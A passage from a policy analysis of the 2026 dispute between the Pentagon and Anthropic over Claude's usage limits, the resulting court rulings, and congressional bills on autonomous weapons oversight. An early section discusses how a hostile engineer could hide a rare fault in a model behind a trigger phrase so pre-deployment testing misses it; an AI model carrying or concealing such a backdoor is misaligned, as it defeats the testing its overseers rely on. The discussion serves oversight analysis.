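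A contract limit, like Eisenhower's predelegation, concerns only permission. A refusal trained into the model is more like a coded lock, because it works even if nobody from the company is watching. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unexpected refusal could be much more dangerous in a military operation.

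The department can look for such behaviour before it installs a model. Lin gave this great weight, because Claude does not change once installed and any update is a new model that the department can test first. But rare faults are as hard to find in a model as in a weapon. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A hostile engineer could make the fault even harder to find by having an unusual phrase trigger it. Michael's worry about hidden behaviour was therefore reasonable, and Lin was probably too confident that testing would find it. But the worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier here than other AI models. Hegseth also made the problem worse in January, when he issued a memorandum that listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. In it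 he told officials to arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

The government argued that Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the department did not trust it. A supplier with strong convictions may have more reason to interfere with its product than one that does not care how customers use it. But a supplier that openly refuses a use also gives its customer valuable information. If the customer punishes it for that, other suppliers will learn to agree and keep their doubts to themselves. The department will then find it harder to tell which supplier's product fails, a problem economists would call adverse selection.

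The government's conduct suggests it did not greatly fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

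### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws. By early December 2026 the results were as follows:

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement law | District court, San Francisco | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
| Trump's ban on use by all federal agencies | District court, San Francisco | Lin blocked it |
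| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Lin blocked it |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 security law | Appeals court, Washington | Judges upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at a company arguing openly over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors.

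Section 3252 also requires the secretary, before excluding a supplier, to tell the relevant congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters, and Lin found no such discussion in any of them. Legislators therefore learned of Hegseth's decision but not whether he had considered an alternative, such as simply ending the contract.

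The appeals court was much more willing to defer to the secretary. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. An injunction Lin had issued in March concerned the other law and stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision undid it.

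In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to a blog report on the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

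The two rulings are compatible where they interpret different statutes, but they conflict over whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking. Katsas's concern about unexpected refusals is technically sound and would justify choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop a military caterer or shipbuilder from using Claude for its accounts. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because it explains the breadth of the February orders, which the government barely defended.

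On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but other agencies may use it and military contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

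### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. This implies they had accepted his terms, or at least had not fought them, but he had a reason to make Anthropic feel isolated. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. It is unclear from either arrangement what limits, if any, the company kept.

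OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to the news site The Information. His judgement should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's reported deal |
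|---|---|---|
| Form of limit | Clauses in a usage policy | A "safety layer" |
| Could the supplier enforce it on classified networks? | No | Not publicly established |
| Pentagon's response | Ban and designation | Agreement |

OpenAI may have kept more control in practice than Anthropic's clauses provided if the layer is software that blocks certain requests. But Amodei was right if the department can switch the layer off, or if it blocks only what is already illegal. How much control OpenAI kept depends on who controls the settings, as it did with the Minuteman's lock.

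Competition makes any one company's limits hard to maintain. After the ban, a partner of Anthropic with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals can expect similar business if they accept terms that Anthropic refuses. But some employees of two rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. So did former service secretaries and Leon Panetta, who had briefed Obama on Stuxnet as CIA director.

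### A check on the military, or on its civilian leaders?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, was the only outside group to back the government in the Washington case. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In a statement after Lin's ruling, it objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It argues that those who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public.

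This is right in principle. A contract limit would check the military on civilians' behalf if officers wanted to use Claude in a way that elected leaders had forbidden. But here the president and the defence secretary themselves wanted to be free of the limit, so it constrained civilian leaders. Amodei was not elected, and if civilians have the right to be wrong, as Feaver argues, that right applies against contractors as well as generals.

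But a refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth said he had many alternatives, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Lin left it free to do so, as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic's leverage over the department came from the time needed to replace Claude, which Hegseth put at no more than six months, a long time in a war. The department could reduce this dependence by keeping a second model ready on the same networks, which would give it more control without losing a competent supplier or punishing anyone.

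The argument from accountability also leaves out Congress, which is a principal too and had set no rule on either of the disputed uses. Anthropic was filling that gap, but it was a poor substitute for legislators because a company can change its terms whenever its managers or investors change their minds. Anthropic had already loosened its own terms for national security customers. The dispute helped prompt bills that would limit autonomous weapons and surveillance.

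Anthropic was more useful as a source of information than as a check on the department. Hegseth's January order was public, but few people reading "any lawful use" would have guessed that the department was insisting on freedom to use the model behind a chatbot in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They learned this because Anthropic refused in public, a form of fire-alarm oversight by one of the few outsiders who knew both the product and the terms.

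Suppliers that raise such an alarm now have uncertain protection. Lin's ruling covers Anthropic's public statements. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the ruling leaves open whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are also protected speech. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a defence secretary can exclude a supplier after a similar dispute by showing that its refusal created a security risk, without showing that the supplier meant harm.

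## What Congress is told, and the bills of 2026

Congress can't rely on suppliers like Anthropic to warn it about every weapon. Each of the last three NDAAs orders the Defense Department to report on some aspect of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee moved for the first time to regulate the weapons themselves.

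### Three duties to report

The department must send all three reports to the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each house. Their members and cleared staff can read classified material. Other legislators usually have to ask for access, and voters can see only published material.

Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the defence secretary to notify the committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days of making it, with a description of the change and the reasons for it. Congress may therefore learn of a change after programme offices have begun to apply it. The requirement has not been publicly tested, because the department last published a revision in January 2023, eleven months before the law passed. The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would be the first test. If the secretary put some of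 the new rules in a classified annex, department lawyers might argue that the annex did not change the directive and that the secretary did not have to report it.

Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This is the most useful of the three duties because it covers actual weapons and not only rules. No such report appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the department has met its deadlines.

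Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the department to notify congressional committees when it waives the directive's senior review. The committees cannot stop the weapon by objecting, but they can question officials or cut its funding. The number of notices so far is not public. The requirement may not cover some ways around the rules. For example, if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board dropped one of the directive's testing rules, that might not count as waiving the senior review.

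### Decisions that trigger no report

Many of the decisions that determine how much a weapon does without a person fall outside all three duties.

| Decision or event | What the three duties give Congress |
|---|---|
| The secretary rewrites part of the directive | A notice within 30 days |
| The three senior officials approve a lethal autonomous weapon | An entry in the yearly report |
| The deputy secretary waives the senior review | A notice |
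| A service classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous | Nothing |
| A service uses an exemption for defensive weapons | Nothing at the time |
| A laboratory builds a prototype that chooses targets | Nothing |
| Officers adopt software that proposes targets | Nothing |
| A weapon attacks the wrong target in a test | Nothing |

A service's decision to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous matters most, because it keeps the weapon out of both the senior review and the yearly report.

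Committee staff could catch many mistakes by reading a sample of the exemption documents that programmes are supposed to write. Suppose a service has decided that 39 weapons need no review and is wrong about four of them. If staff picked ten files at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would be

1 − (29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.71

Even five files would give a chance of about 44 per cent. This form of police-patrol oversight would require few resources, but the staff would need someone who could tell from a technical file that a "target group" is really a type of target.

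### The Coons–Reed bill

On 8 June 2026 two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of the defence appropriations subcommittee and Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707). It is the most important of the year's bills because the Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA largely follows it, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. It would also write into law, with several changes, much of Directive 3000.09's review.

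| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides on fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Cyber weapons | All excluded | Excluded only if reasonably judged non-lethal |
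| What officials can waive | The senior review, but not the legal review | The updated legal review, but not the under secretary's verification |

The department would place each autonomous weapon in one of two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails. A Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk, and nearly any weapon with an explosive warhead would be in this level. The bill applies the same rules to both levels, including the same verification, although a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) presents the levels as scaling oversight to risk. The bill calls them levels of "human judgment", but they measure danger rather than what a person must do.

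The under secretary for research and engineering would verify that a weapon met the bill's conditions. A single official would be easier to hold responsible than three who can blame one another. But the under secretary for policy, who is best placed to judge a weapon's political danger, would no longer have a say. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the department's work on new technology and has reason to want it in use.

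The three-year limit would stop an old approval from lasting indefinitely. Weapons that the department had exempted under the directive would also need verification, unless one of the bill's own exceptions covered them. However, if engineers retrained a drone's software every week, it would go through about 156 versions in three years. A "substantially similar" variant of a verified weapon would also count as verified, and because the bill names nobody to judge the similarity, the programme office would probably decide.

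The waiver for legal review appears to contain a drafting mistake. The under secretary could "temporarily" waive an updated review "for longer than one year" in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters presumably meant no longer than one year, but the text sets no upper limit. The waiver would also reverse the directive's approach, which lets officials skip the senior review in an emergency but never the legal one. The military could then use a weapon in war with only a preliminary legal opinion, written before anyone had tested the weapon.

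It is unclear whether the bill would cover target-selection software such as Maven. The bill requires verification of any "artificial intelligence capability". It does not define that term, which could include software that proposes targets. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the department could cite that exemption to keep such software out of the review.

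The bill's exceptions for defensive weapons partly copy the directive's but have broader effects. A missile defence system that skips senior review under the directive must still pass tests, whereas a weapon excepted under the bill would be exempt from the statutory duties to test it, monitor it and give operators a way to switch it off. The directive's rules would still apply to a system like Patriot, but only as long as the department chose to keep them. The bill's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still cover excepted weapons.

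### An objection from one committee

The last exception covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to complete the bill's review and decide that the weapon was "safer and more reliable" for its purpose than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the four defence committees of the intended use, and the exception would apply if none objected within 30 days.

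This is a stricter standard than the one in Coons's summary, under which people must be able to override a weapon until its reliability is "comparable to manned systems". But "safer" can be measured in different ways. Suppose that, under jamming, 100 supervised drones hit 30 correct targets and one wrong one, while 100 unsupervised drones hit 80 correct targets and two wrong ones. The unsupervised drones make twice as many mistakes per launch, but fewer per 100 correct hits (2.5 against 3.3). The bill leaves the choice of measure to the secretary.

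The power to object would probably be unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had allowed the attorney general to suspend a deportation unless either house voted to overrule the decision. The House overruled the suspension for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the Supreme Court held that the House had no power to do so. Congress can change the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislature only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A single committee's objection is neither passed by both houses nor presented to the president.

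The Court struck down the House's vote against Chadha even though the vote only restored the ordinary rule, which was deportation. That weakens the defense that an objection under the clause changes nothing because it only leaves the weapon under the ordinary rules.

Removing the objection could leave Congress worse off than if it had never written the exception. In Chadha's case, the justices struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If lawyers treated this bill the same way, the secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon after only notifying the committees. The secretary would have no such power if they removed the whole exception. The bill contains no instruction on which to remove. A court might never decide, because few people could show that the exemption had injured them, as they would need to do to sue. The department's own lawyers, who work for the official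 whom the clause restrains, would then decide.

The clause could still work as a threat. Congress has kept enacting committee vetoes since 1983, and although presidents have kept declaring them invalid, agencies have often respected them because the same committees control their budgets. A legally safer version would make the secretary wait while Congress held a fast vote on a joint resolution to block the weapon. But the president could veto that resolution, and 34 of the 100 senators would be enough to sustain the veto.

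### Slotkin, Kelly and the House bill

Three other bills take different approaches. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729) in July with Tom Barrett, a Republican, and two other Democrats.

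| | Slotkin, S. 4113 | Kelly, S. 4682 | House bill, H.R. 9729 | Senate committee's NDAA text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate human judgment and supervision | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop | Appropriate judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Main check | Existing directive; secretary certifies any waiver | Testing director certifies before fielding | A person verifies targets, for five years | The directive's review, written into law, plus testing |
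| Nuclear weapons | AI may not execute a launch or detonation | No rule | No rule | AI may not decide on a launch or detonation |
| Surveillance in the US | Restricted | No rule | No rule | Restricted |
| Incident repository | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Slotkin's bill has the clearest standard for a waiver. The secretary could waive the rule on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, for up to a year at a time, but could not delegate the decision. The secretary would have to certify that the weapon was no more likely to depart from its commander's intent than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. Congress would receive the certification within five days, in unclassified form with a classified annex if necessary.

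Meeting that standard requires a documented human error rate, which may not exist. The CIA and its critics couldn't agree on how many civilians drone strikes had killed, and the Israeli military rarely tried to count. If nobody knows how often people attack the wrong target, a secretary can't honestly certify that a machine does no worse. The requirement might usefully push the department to measure human mistakes, but a secretary in a hurry could choose a comparison that makes the machine look good.

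Kelly's bill would give the decision to an official outside the programmes, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision. As part of the review, independent testers would try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and they would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. The bill contains no waiver. It would also let operators report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal, which would give fire-alarm oversight a source inside the armed forces. Finally, it would set up an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm.

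The bill's design rules are weaker. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A contractor could avoid providing a halt button by designing a weapon for which one would not be appropriate. The certification would also depend on a testing office that has lost most of its staff.

The House bill is the only one of the three that clearly covers software that merely proposes targets, because it applies to any use of force involving an AI-enabled system. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a secondary source, or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. The bill does not specify when the verification must happen. If it must happen before the attack, the bill would effectively ban weapons that choose their own targets during those five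 years, except in missile defence.

The verification might not have prevented the worst mistakes in Iran or Gaza. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated database, which still listed the school in Minab as a military site, could have counted as a non-AI source. An intercepted phone call with a male voice would also have counted. A second source helps only if it is current, independent of the first and relevant to the likely error.

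In a statement from the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), Beyer said his bill would ensure that a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop". The bill's text is looser because it accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and a supervisor watching many drones at once could count as oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) praises the bill for addressing the right question but argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The bill also requires the department to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force, which could help investigators.

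The bill would require the department to report to Congress once, within a year, on its procedures and how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. The department would not have to count the mistakes that the procedures had caught or missed.

Two other Senate bills cover matters that these leave out. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) extends to semi-autonomous weapons. It would also require records of how people and machines selected targets and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them, a step the Senate committee did not take.

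### Nuclear launch, incidents and a robotics command

The Senate committee's ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would stop a president from authorizing software in advance to retaliate if Washington were destroyed, a machine version of Eisenhower's predelegation, but it would still allow software to warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president with only minutes to decide might have little besides that recommendation to go on, so the ban would keep a person in charge without ensuring that the person could question the recommendation.

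The incident repository comes from Kelly's bill, which describes it in more detail. The department would record malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack it. Kelly modelled it on aviation's safety reporting systems and wanted two classified briefings for Congress each year. With such a repository, the department might have linked the false missile tracks that Patriot units saw in Kuwait with those in Jordan before anyone died. It would probably help more than another rule about human judgment, if people could report mistakes without damaging their careers.

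The committee also proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, more than three months before Hegseth announced his own Autonomous Warfare Command. The Arms Control Association describes the proposal as a mandate, while a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee describes it as permission. A mandate would let Congress define the command's powers and reporting requirements in the same law, while permission would give Hegseth more freedom to design the command himself.

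### The defence bill in December 2026

None of these proposals appears to be law yet. The Armed Services Committee sent its draft to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784*. On 14 July senators voted 50–46 in favor of considering it, but the motion needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The majority leader tried to bring it up again several times that month.

The House passed its own version, but by mid-October the full Senate had not, so Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared the House version with the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include robust limits. No final text appears to have been published by early December, so it is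 too early to say whether any provision survived.

The two versions differ most over who writes the rules. The Senate committee's text would put requirements for review, testing and human control into law. The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. A compromise could therefore cover the subjects in the Senate text but let the Pentagon set the standards. Reporting of AI incidents may be easier to agree on, because a draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes it too.

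House members also tried to amend their version. In June Barrett offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would ban offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, but let the secretary waive the ban. His joint bill with Beyer a month later contained no waiver. Axios, in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, judged the NDAA the most likely place for any such limits. The Senate does not have to pass its own version first. In several recent years, leaders of the armed services committees have negotiated a final text privately and brought it to both houses in December. This method is quick but gives most members little chance to notice that a phrase such as "when appropriate" has been added or removed.

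### Whether to put the directive into law

Supporters of legislation point out that the current rules last only as long as the executive wants them to. Department directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress's approval, the critic Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026). The rewrite that Trump ordered in June shows that the concern is practical. A statute would force a secretary who wanted looser rules to ask for them in public.

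A law would also make clearer what "any lawful use" permits in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. Currently, Anthropic's rivals can accept that phrase without learning much about what their models may do. If Congress prohibited certain uses, suppliers would no longer have to negotiate those limits themselves, and a company that refused to allow those uses would not lose business to one that agreed.

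The Pentagon has replied that it already keeps to the limits Slotkin proposed. A department official said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to a report carried by Newswav. If so, the bill would require little change from the department, though "involvement" could mean no more than switching the weapon on.

The main argument against codifying the directive is that Congress might make weak terms permanent. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be no clearer in law, but the department could answer critics by saying that Congress had approved it. Correcting it would then require both houses and the president to agree. The Senate committee reduced this danger by listing what a weapon must include, such as a means of intervention and records of its target selection. The Coons–Reed exceptions would increase it, because they remove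 some duties the directive now imposes.

Law can also keep good terms in place for too long. Slotkin's bill ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023". This would prevent the Trump administration from weakening those rules, but also a later administration from improving them. An expiry date would force Congress to review the law, though the whole law might then lapse during an unrelated dispute.

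Another objection is that secrecy makes a statute hard to enforce. Foreign victims can rarely sue, and Congress may not know that a service has misclassified a weapon. Congress can still use the budget, as it did to keep the A-10 flying. The Senate's draft NDAA, for example, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until the committees receive a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could attach a similar penalty to a late report on autonomous weapons.

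Congress could also require the department to list every weapon that a service has judged exempt from senior review, with the reasons. Neither the Coons–Reed bill nor those of Slotkin, Kelly and Beyer would require this. The list could stay classified, and it would not slow any programme, because the services are already supposed to have the documents.
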